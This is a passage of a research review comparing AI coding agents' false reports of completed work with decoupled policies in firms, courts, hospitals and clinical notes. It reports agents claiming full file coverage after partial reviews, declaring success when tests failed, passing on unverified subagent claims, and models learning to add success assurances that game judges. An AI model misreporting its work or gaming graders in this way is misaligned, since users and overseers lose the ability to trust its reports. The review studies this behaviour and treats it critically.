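The planted defects show whether the unread files mattered. Each run counts once for every defect in its task.

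| Type of run | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, claimed full coverage | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete, gap not disclosed | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents missed defects 1.8 times as often in runs where they overstated what they had reviewed as in runs where they touched every file. This was mostly because they had not seen the evidence. Agents reported the defect 83.2% of the time when every relevant line had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

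Runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so a true limitation notice was not a sign of better work. This is partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to spot. The notice still helped the reader. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called a group of 113 unread ones "the main gap". It missed one of the three defects, but readers would know which proofs to check next.

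Incomplete runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at almost the same rate as incomplete runs overall, which missed 1,360 of 2,365, or 57.5%. Among incomplete reviews, then, the false claim was not a sign of unusually poor work. The main harm of the claim is that it gives readers a reason not to check the work.

Opening a file is also only part of reviewing it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof that contained an error and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also said it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, but the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the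 text. A log would record that the model had opened the file, so checking the log would not expose this kind of false review claim.

### More helpers and more capable models

Coding agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are separate model sessions that report back to the main one. If agents skip files because the job is long, splitting it up should help. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, requiring delegation in half the runs and forbidding it in the rest.

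| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that left a file untouched | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of those runs that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading runs in total | 276 | 183 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough, and misleading reports fell by about a third because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was still incomplete, the agents were less likely to disclose it. The Claude models accounted for this change. The GPT models gave misleading reports in more than 90% of their incomplete runs, with or without delegation.

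One possible reason is that a subagent skipped a file but reported its part as finished, and the main agent passed the claim on. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its safety report on Opus 5 that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. In that case the main agent acts as an output checker that reads only its subagents' reports, and its false statement to the user may be unintentional.

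Within each family, more capable models were no more likely to disclose that their reviews were incomplete. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each family included only three models, and the GPT models were all so close to 100% that a difference would have been hard to see.

Comparisons between successive versions are a little more encouraging. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran the scoring programs of two benchmarks on agents' saved work and looked for final messages that claimed success where the rerun showed failure. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer of these false claims than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer than Opus 5. Only the drop between the GPT models was clearly larger than chance would explain. But GPT-6.1 Sol also passed 37 of the 66 tasks, while its predecessor passed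 19, so it had fewer failures to misreport. A lower count of false claims therefore doesn't show that a model has become more candid about failing.

On their other benchmark, a set of long professional tasks, false claims ranged from 17 in 97 tasks for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 29 of Sonnet's 55 cases, the researchers found no concrete defect behind the claim. Typically the agent said all checks had passed when its own figures were already below the required standard. Sediqin and colleagues point out that a false report does not prove the agent knew it was false. An agent can easily be wrong about whether its work is good enough.

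### Reports from real software projects

OverclaimBench measures one kind of claim on researcher-designed tasks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and agents in public software projects in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They first collected cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. The 339 claims they could analyse fall into four categories, and a few fit more than one.

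| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent had sent the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", based on output that showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio, presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version |

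In many of these cases the agent had done real work but claimed more than the work justified. One agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the program would start without hanging. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. A checker reading the log would see that the test passed, so it would also have to judge whether the test supported the agent's claim.

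Cases that a user noticed and an agent admitted are probably not typical of all false claims. To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues separately annotated 435 randomly sampled reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37.2%. That is lower than the 54.6% of all OverclaimBench runs that were misleading. The definitions differ, but ordinary work should produce a lower rate, since much of it is less tedious than reading 519 documents. The 37.2% may be an undercount, because the annotators could not confirm or refute every claim from the surviving records. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical of developers.

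After a user objected, resolving the problem took a median of three more user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raise the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though broken software would annoy them even if the agent had reported it honestly.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87.0% of the claims that the annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers gave the same model the report and the complete log but only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%. In the rubric experiments, a judge likewise missed empty claims until it was instructed to look for them.

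Looking up a claim in the log can also give false reassurance. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support were somewhere in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures. The researchers' checker also tests whether the words around a number identify the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. However, it could certify only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and most of the rest were sound.

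A smaller comparison suggests that agents' admissions of partial failure deserve more trust than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then checked their final reports against the records. In six of 42 reports on newly built agents and three of 19 on improved ones, the coding agent claimed to have completed work when the records contradicted it. None of the reports admitting partial failure conflicted with the records.

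### OpenAI's o3 and the developers' own measures

Researchers had described false claims of this kind well before OverclaimBench. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as one of several reports confirming that agents claim to have taken actions they never took.

OpenAI later gave its own explanation in GPT-5's system card, the report on safety and behaviour that a developer publishes with a model. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary, OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is the most direct link between rewards and false reports in a released model, since OpenAI could inspect its own training. But it is a developer's account of its own product, and outsiders can't check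 it without the training records.

OpenAI reported reducing the problem in later models by training them on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models, which came after this change, still claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled in 93.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that narrow corrections won't be enough. But they did not test o3, so their figures can't show whether the change helped. The tasks also differ, and a model that learns to admit failure on an impossible task may not learn to admit that it stopped early on a long one.

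Developers now measure this behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. OverclaimBench results can't confirm or refute the developers' scores, because the rate of overclaiming depends heavily on how long and tedious the tasks are.

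### Two explanations that OverclaimBench did not test

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have produced these reports. Graders may have been unable to see whether the agent had done the work, and so rewarded reports that looked successful. These graders might also have rated an honest report of unfinished work below a false report of completion, which would have discouraged disclosure.

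The second explanation is goal misgeneralization. If agents could finish every training task, then doing the work and reporting it as done always went together in training, and the difference between them would first show on a long review.

OverclaimBench tests models after training, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Both predict that agents will claim to have finished long reviews when they haven't.

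Smaller experiments do show that the first mechanism can work. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's commands. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. In a forum discussion of the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one commenter described a word game in which each pair of words must appear in a common phrase. The model learned to claim that its phrases were very common even when they weren't, because the model that scored it accepted the claim.

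But Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a fixed, persuasive response with no information about the question won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. The effect of training therefore depends on the grader, as it did in the rubric experiments. None of this evidence shows how Anthropic, OpenAI or the other developers graded the agents in OverclaimBench.

### Greenblatt's argument

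Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the April 2026 essay that started that discussion, makes the broadest case for the first explanation. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, argues that current models tend towards "apparent-success-seeking", meaning they try to appear to have done well, sometimes at the expense of actually doing well. He suspects this comes from a collection of habits that were rewarded in training, combined with motivated reasoning, and does not think it usually involves a deliberate plan.

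According to one reader's summary of the argument, training can favor one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On tasks that are hard to check, the grader cannot distinguish success from the appearance of success. Appearing successful takes less effort than succeeding, so training tends to produce models that aim to appear successful. The length penalty in the invented example of eight agents had the same effect.

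Greenblatt's evidence comes mainly from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, the model said it had not.

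Greenblatt also tried a simple output check to stop agents from quitting early. A program let them finish only after they wrote a set sentence declaring that they had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. The instructions told them to write it only if it was true, but they sometimes wrote it when it was false. Nobody trained the model on this check, so it must already have had the tendency. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts of a task where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. He also thinks that a penalty for length, or the risk of running out of context, may have taught them to stop early.

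Greenblatt acknowledges that his experience may not be typical. He often gives agents very large, loosely specified projects and leaves them to work alone, and he expects far fewer problems when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. His essay also gives few counts, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens. OverclaimBench later supplied counts for one part of the argument, using tasks where anyone with the log can check how much the agent covered. If Greenblatt's explanation also applies there, the graders used in training either lacked the logs or made little use of them.

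Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost eliminated. He thought it would very likely persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it. One commenter noted that Anthropic claimed improvements in many of these behaviours when it announced Claude Opus 4.7. The later Opus 5 still claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete OverclaimBench runs, but those tasks differ from Greenblatt's, and his forecast runs until April 2027.

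### Objections to the argument

Several readers questioned whether "misaligned" is the right word. An agent that does poor work and calls it good may be unable to see what is wrong with it, and Greenblatt agrees that many of his examples are ambiguous for this reason. His best reply is that agents often identify the problem as soon as someone asks. This is some evidence that they already knew, but not proof, because asking also directs the agent to the problem. Inability is a much less convincing explanation for OverclaimBench, where the agents only had to open more files or say that they hadn't.

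A commenter who works at an AI lab accepted Greenblatt's specific claims but thought he had left out the good news. The commenter said that current models do not scheme against their developers or act strategically to hide their mistakes, and that they generally admit to mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed, and said that models usually do admit to them when asked directly. This makes the behaviour less alarming as a sign of hidden aims, but it doesn't help a user who sees a confident report and has no reason to ask.

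Another commenter challenged Greenblatt's remark that a colleague who behaved like this would seem pathologically dishonest to him. A person who repeatedly oversells their work is dishonest, but if a hundred new employees each made the same mistake once, their manager would blame inexperience. Each session with an agent is in some ways like a new employee's first day. But unlike a new employee, who learns from being corrected, an agent will usually start the next session with the same habit unless its developer retrains it or someone changes its instructions.

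One reader criticized Greenblatt from the opposite side, saying he was too generous in attributing the behaviour to something like subconscious drives. The reader thought everything he describes would also fit a model trying as hard as it can to produce whatever training would have rewarded. We can't tell from reports and logs which explanation is right, because both kinds of model would write the same false sentence.

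Another reader thought the problem was not unique to AI. People in large organisations, the reader argued, also hide mistakes and exaggerate what they have finished, because looking competent helps them get hired and promoted, much as training preserves model behaviour that looks competent. The reader thought the problem might even be easier to fix in AI, because changing a model takes far fewer resources than changing an organisation. The comparison is plausible where managers see only the report, but the reader gave no evidence of how often people do this or how far their reports differ from their work.

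## Equal-opportunity policies in American firms

Sociologists have studied gaps of this kind in organisations for decades, though more often in whole firms than in individual employees. The classic case is how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination at work. Employers wrote policies, opened offices and ran training sessions. Researchers later compared these measures with changes in who became a manager, and read court opinions to see how much credit judges gave the measures.

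### Why organisations adopt rules they hardly use

An organisation's formal structure consists of the offices, positions and programmes it lists on paper, and the policies that connect them. The usual explanation for such structures was that they helped organisations coordinate complicated work, but researchers repeatedly found organisations that broke their own rules, left decisions unimplemented and kept inspections too vague to control anything.

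Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that many organisations adopt structures because other people expect them to. A firm with a personnel department looks properly run whether or not the department picks better staff, and following an accepted procedure protects the firm from charges of negligence. Meyer and Rowan call these shared expectations "myths" because people accept the procedures without checking whether they work, though some may.

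Rules that win outside approval often interfere with daily work. Suppose a company requires three managers to interview every applicant. A department that needs someone by Monday might hire a manager's friend and fill in the interview forms afterwards. Enforcing the rule strictly would slow down hiring, and dropping it would make the company look careless. The company can avoid both problems by keeping the rule and not looking closely at what departments do. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of formal rules from actual work "decoupling", and argue that such organisations replace inspection with "a logic of confidence and good faith".

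Their paper offers a theory of how such a gap could last for years without anyone planning to deceive outsiders. It doesn't show how common these gaps are.

### A law that left discrimination undefined

The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied this idea to civil rights law in a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. According to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work from the podcast Talking About Organizations, the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define "discrimination". Employers had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure compliance.

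Many American firms responded to federal laws on employment discrimination with measures that outsiders could see. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) lists equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies against discrimination. None of the laws explicitly required any particular structure. Some employers gave the new offices no real authority, and some failed to notice when managers used formal evaluations to cover up discrimination. Employers' lawyers reassured them that the structures would help protect them from liability.

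Such measures are only symbolic compliance if they change little in practice. An equal-opportunity office shows that an employer is paying attention to the law, but it may also stop managers from discriminating. Finding out whether it does requires looking at what happened after the office opened.

### Courts that credited the policy

Courts could examine whether firms' equal-opportunity structures worked, and Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied whether they did. The researchers used a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, which they drew by sorting the opinions in a legal database by date and taking every fiftieth one. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each opinion treated 45 types of structure, including grievance procedures, employee handbooks and plans for reducing staff.

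The students recorded whether the court mentioned a structure, whether it treated the structure as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, and whether it deferred to the structure. A court deferred if it took the structure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether the structure was adequate, or while ignoring strong evidence that it wasn't.

Krieger and colleagues describe several cases, including one from 1984 in which an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination against a hospital, partly because the dismissed employee had not used the grievance procedure. The personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The hospital also said it had dismissed him as part of a reduction in staff, and the court did not ask whether the reduction was real, although he was the only person to lose his job.

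In other cases, courts recognized a policy's flaws but still counted it in the employer's favor. A woman who sued over sexual harassment in New York showed that her employer's policy required her to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. The policy also gave no protection against retaliation. In 2000 the court acknowledged these features but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

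Courts did not always defer to employers. When a power company refused to promote a woman because her husband also worked there, it cited its rule against employing relatives. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there and that promoting her would not have broken it. Examining a policy could also help an employer, as when a court found that a school district had properly followed its procedure in disciplining a teacher.

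Deference became more common over time. In the district courts, where cases begin, it occurred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Edelman and colleagues found it most likely when the employee had little power and when the court had to rule on something it could not observe, such as an employer's motive. Courts deferred more in cases about motive than in cases about a hostile workplace, even though the Supreme Court had made harassment policies legally relevant only in the latter.

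Krieger and colleagues estimated the employee's odds of winning at least part of the case (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). Each structure that a court deferred to multiplied those odds by $e^{-1.10}$, or about 0.33. Each structure that a court examined and found adequate multiplied them by $e^{-1.19}$, or about 0.30. An employee with the sample's average chance of winning, 43%, would have about a 20% chance after one structure was deferred to, and about a 19% chance after one was examined and found adequate. So an employer gained almost as much from a structure the court hadn't examined as from one it had examined and approved. Courts also deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and found adequate.

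These estimates don't establish that deference decided the cases, because a judge who already believed the employer might have mentioned the policy only to support the conclusion. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that written opinions can't rule this out. They do have some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that conservative judges cite policies as an excuse. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more.

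The pattern also held when employers asked to win without a trial, a stage at which courts must not draw inferences against the employee. Krieger and colleagues think judges who did so were probably unaware that they were drawing an inference. That is plausible, but it assumes that judges follow the rule whenever they notice that it applies. A court that deferred to an employer's policy without examining it may still have reached the right result, since the employer may have treated the employee fairly.

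The judge that gave full marks to an announcement of a derivation made a similar mistake by accepting a sign of the work without checking for the work itself. Unlike the derivation, though, the employers' policies usually existed. A closer comparison may be the coding agent that truthfully said it had compiled all 221 modules and left the reader to assume it had read them.

### Which measures changed who became a manager

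Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, found large differences in how useful visible measures were, which gave courts something to examine. They studied 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, combining the workforce figures employers must send the federal government each year with interviews about when each workplace had adopted any of seven kinds of programme.

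The researchers compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between employers, such as a long-standing commitment to fairness. They also adjusted for changes over time that affected every workplace, and for many that affected only some, including growth, lawsuits and the local supply of workers.

They estimated the change in the odds that a manager belonged to a given group. If the estimate for a programme is $\beta$, the percentage change in the odds is

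$$100 \times (e^{\beta} - 1)$$

After an employer set up a diversity committee, $\beta$ for black women was 0.242, which converts to a rise of 27%. Few managers were black women to begin with, so this raised their share only from about 1.4% to 1.8% in the average workplace that set up a committee. The table converts the other estimates the same way and leaves out changes too small to distinguish from chance.

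| Programme | Workplaces using it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | 39% | no clear change | −6% | no clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | 19% | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
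| Networking programme | 19% | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | 11% | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

Training was the second most common programme, and no group's odds clearly rose after it. The broadest gains followed the first three programmes, in each of which the employer made particular people responsible for progress. An affirmative action plan, for example, requires an employer to review its workforce every year, set goals and timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities, and name someone to oversee the effort. Kalev and colleagues argue that if diversity is everyone's job but nobody's main job, managers will neglect it when they have production targets to meet.

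The other programmes sometimes worked better when somebody was responsible for the results. In workplaces that had a plan, a committee or dedicated staff, the odds for black women rose by about 35% after mentoring was introduced. There was no clear change in workplaces that had none of these. The same programme had different effects in different workplaces, so a list of an employer's programmes would be a poor guide to their effects.

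The comparison can't prove that the programmes caused the changes. A new chief executive who cared about equality might have both set up a committee and promoted more women, and comparing a workplace with its own past doesn't rule that out. "Managers" also includes everyone above the first level of supervision, so the gains may have come mostly in the lowest ranks of management.

Employers reported the workforce figures themselves, so they could have improved them by giving existing jobs grander titles. Some scholars think this happened in the 1970s. Kalev and colleagues tested for it by dropping the few workplaces with sudden jumps, and separately by using only data from 1990 onward. The findings held both times. Gradual retitling is harder to rule out, but it could explain the pattern only if it were more common after firms set up a committee than after they introduced training.

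### Policies that people ignore and practices that do not help

Most of the training sessions seem to have taken place as described, so they do not fit the usual picture of symbolic compliance. Of the workplaces that trained their managers, 70% made the training compulsory, and 98% of the programmes had a live instructor. An investigator who checked attendance would have found employers doing what their policies said, but the sessions were not followed by more diverse management.

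Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, treat these as two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but does not follow it, as when a department fills in interview forms for interviews that never happened. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the policy, but the practice does little to achieve its intended goal. They argue that the second kind has become more common and has greater consequences. As organisations try to monitor activities whose effects are unclear, they add more internal structures, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their main goals.

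Language models can have both gaps. An agent that claims to have read forty files after reading twenty-five has a gap between what it says and what it did. The medical model that learned to add disclaimers has a gap between what it did and the result, because it added them but its safety ratings barely changed. Checking for disclaimers would expose the first kind of gap but miss the second.

Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that fixing the first gap can make the second worse. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for responsibly caught fish or fairly traded coffee. Wijen calls such fields opaque because customers can't tell from the product how a firm treated its workers or the environment, and even experts struggle to trace or measure the effects of a particular farming practice.

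In an opaque field, a firm can easily adopt a standard in name only. The people who run the standard try to make this harder with detailed, uniform rules, strong incentives to follow them, and lists of best practices, and these do make it harder. But the field is opaque partly because local conditions vary and causes interact, so a uniform rule will suit some places badly and discourage people from using their own judgement.

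Suppose a coffee standard requires farmers to protect streams from soil washing off their land. Inspectors can't easily measure the soil, so the standard's managers require a ten-metre strip of trees along every stream. Inspectors can check that with a tape measure, so more farmers comply. But on one steep farm, most of the soil reaches the stream from a track higher up. The farmer used to maintain drains beside the track and now spends that time on the trees, so the stream is dirtier even though the farm's compliance has improved.

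Wijen suggests reducing the conflict by designing the main rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging adopters to take on the goal as their own, and developing separate standards for special conditions. He doesn't think these measures can remove the conflict completely. His paper illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, and he notes that studies have reached different conclusions about whether sustainability standards improve outcomes.

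The employment research suggests that the conflict is milder when someone can count the result. An affirmative action plan requires the employer to compare its workforce with a numerical goal every year, so what the employer monitors is close to what the plan is meant to achieve. Kalev and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,091 federal contractors, which found that setting goals had positive effects even though the goals were wildly optimistic and hardly any employer met them. External checks may also help. Kalev and Dobbin, in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, found that government compliance reviews of contractors seemed to produce more lasting change than lawsuits did, although the effects depended on the regulatory climate.

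### Gaps without deceit

A gap between policy and practice can arise without bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied how multinational companies carried out their social responsibility policies. In some companies, managers exploited knowing more than outsiders did. In others, the gap arose because managers facing conflicting demands responded in different ways, with no plan to mislead. Outsiders could not have told these cases apart by reading the companies' policies.

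Some symbolic policies are also eventually put into practice. In *From Ritual to Reality*, Tilcsik (2010) followed a government agency in a formerly communist country that adopted new budgeting rules for show but kept budgeting as before. To keep up appearances, it hired people trained in the new methods. These employees believed in the rules, and as they gained influence, the agency began to follow the rules.

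This weakens the case against symbolic measures, since an office that a court or regulator insists on, with a budget and staff, may become more than symbolic. But one agency can't show how often that happens. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, still lists the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective as a question for future research. Kalev and colleagues offer a partial answer in their finding that it helps to make somebody responsible for the result.

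### How far the comparison with models goes

The comparison works best for the evaluators. A court judging what a manager was thinking and a language model judging whether an agent read some files both lack direct evidence, and both can rely instead on a sign that often accompanies good conduct. Either can do this without being biased towards the party it is judging. Liberal judges who deferred to equal-opportunity policies ruled more like conservative ones, much as a safety judge that agreed well with people still favoured harmful text that began with an apology.

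The order of events is also similar. Employers created their offices and policies before the courts gave them much credit, and GRPO can reward a claim of compliance only after some response already contains one. The training experiments directly measured whether credit then makes signs of compliance more common, which the court studies don't show. Krieger and colleagues argue that rulings for employers reinforce the belief that ineffective structures will protect them, but they did not measure whether employers adopted more such structures as a result.

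Employers decided what compliance looked like, lawyers repeated it, and courts eventually adopted it, so the legal standard itself changed. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the people the law regulates help determine what it requires. The judge in a training run normally stays the same while the model changes, but something similar could happen between runs. Li and colleagues had AI models draft rubric criteria while looking at a sample response, so a phrase that models often use could end up in the next rubric.

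Even before any court examines them, firms want to avoid lawsuits, save money and keep control over hiring, which helps explain why an employer might choose an office without authority rather than one with it. A model can learn the habit of claiming compliance without any such motive, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

A firm's equal-opportunity policy usually involves people who can give it substance. An equal-opportunity officer can take the job seriously, an employee can test the grievance procedure by using it, and new staff can turn a ritual into a practice, as they did in the agency Tilcsik studied. When a model writes "I have reviewed all the files", the claim doesn't put anyone in place who might later insist on reading them. A firm that loses a well-publicised case may also suffer damage to its reputation for years, while the damage from a model's false claim falls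 on its developer.

The employment studies also compare policies with outcomes. A claim that something was reviewed is a record of a particular act, so a closer comparison is research that checks hospital records and pollution audits against the work done.

The largest difference is in how approval changes behaviour. A ruling for one employer affects others only if their lawyers and managers hear of it and decide to act, and the rise in deference took decades. In reinforcement learning, each batch of scores changes the model directly, without anyone first deciding whether the lesson is a good one.

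## Hospital records and pollution audits compared with the work done

A tick on a surgical checklist is a simple claim that a check was done. Researchers have tested such claims in hospitals and factories by watching the work or repeating it.

### Surgical checklists in a trial and in routine use

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. They expected it to reduce deaths and complications by improving communication within surgical teams and making care more consistent.

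Ontario later pushed all its hospitals to adopt checklists, which let researchers study them in ordinary use. For *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every acute care hospital in the province when it had adopted a checklist, then used administrative health records to compare the three months before adoption with the three months after. *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, a hospital safety column from Patient Safety Solutions, gives the main results of both studies.

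| Study | Deaths within 30 days, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11% and 7% |
| 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was large enough to distinguish from chance. A small benefit remains possible, but the study was easily large enough to detect an effect like the earlier one. Its hospitals performed 109,341 operations in the three months before adoption, so a death rate of 0.71% means about 776 deaths. For the same number of operations, a rate of 0.65% means about 66 fewer deaths, while the same proportional fall as in the eight hospitals would have meant about 360 fewer.

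One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked off items on the checklist without doing them. Dr Leape of Harvard, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study, raises this doubt in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues knew when each hospital had adopted a checklist, but an adoption date doesn't show what happened in any particular operation.

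Studies elsewhere make the explanation plausible. AHRQ PSNet's *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012) summarises research by Levy and colleagues at a children's hospital, where staff often failed to follow individual checklist items. The researchers blamed how the hospital had introduced the checklist. Most of the health professionals interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* said teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently. Several said colleagues marked the review as complete even when it wasn't.

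Hospitals in Colorado reported that they used surgical safety checklists as standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that use was inconsistent. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) therefore had trained staff at ten hospitals watch the checklist process and record whether teams completed each part. After 854 observations, they concluded that compliance was suboptimal and differed between surgical specialties. The ten hospitals had joined a quality-improvement project, so compliance elsewhere may have been worse.

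However, incomplete use can't fully explain the Ontario result. Patient Safety Solutions points out that the eight hospitals improved even though their teams did not complete every item either. Poor compliance could account for the difference only if Ontario's teams used the checklist much less faithfully than those in the earlier study. They may have, since staff who know they are in a trial have more reason to take the list seriously.

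Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was already below the eight hospitals' rate with it, though differences in patients, operations and record-keeping make the two rates hard to compare. Three months may also have been too short for teams to change how they worked together.

The eight-hospital study may have overstated the checklist's benefit, because a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. For example, introducing the checklist may have changed the culture of the operating theatre, and that change may have mattered more than the 19 items on the list.

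Later research is inconclusive. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 operations in which the infection rate after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. The rate across all types of surgery hardly changed, from 3.13% to 2.96%. When researchers examine many types of operation separately, at least one is fairly likely to show a large change by chance.

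Scotland provides better evidence for the checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, another review, describes a study of hospital admissions there from 2000 to 2014. Deaths among surgical patients fell by a relative 36.6% with the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar trend, so a general improvement in hospital care is an unlikely cause. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of it may have contributed to the fall.

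The Ontario figures therefore fit either kind of decoupling. Staff may have skipped steps, or the steps may have done little for patients who were already receiving good care. To distinguish these, a study would have to observe whether staff did the steps and track patient outcomes in the same operations.

### What emergency doctors wrote and what they did

A doctor's note on one short visit can contain dozens of claims about what the doctor reviewed. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) compared notes from 180 emergency visits with what observers saw and heard. The nine doctors were licensed but still training in emergency medicine at two US teaching hospitals.

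The doctors knew observers were following them, but they thought the study was about how they questioned and examined patients. Berdahl and colleagues concealed its real purpose so that the doctors would write their notes as usual. After learning the real purpose, three of the original twelve doctors withdrew their data, citing privacy.

The researchers checked two parts of each note. The review of systems lists the parts of the body, such as the heart or skin, for which the doctor asked about symptoms. The researchers compared it with audio recordings of the visit. The physical examination lists the parts the doctor examined. The researchers compared it with a form on which an observer in the room marked each action as it happened.

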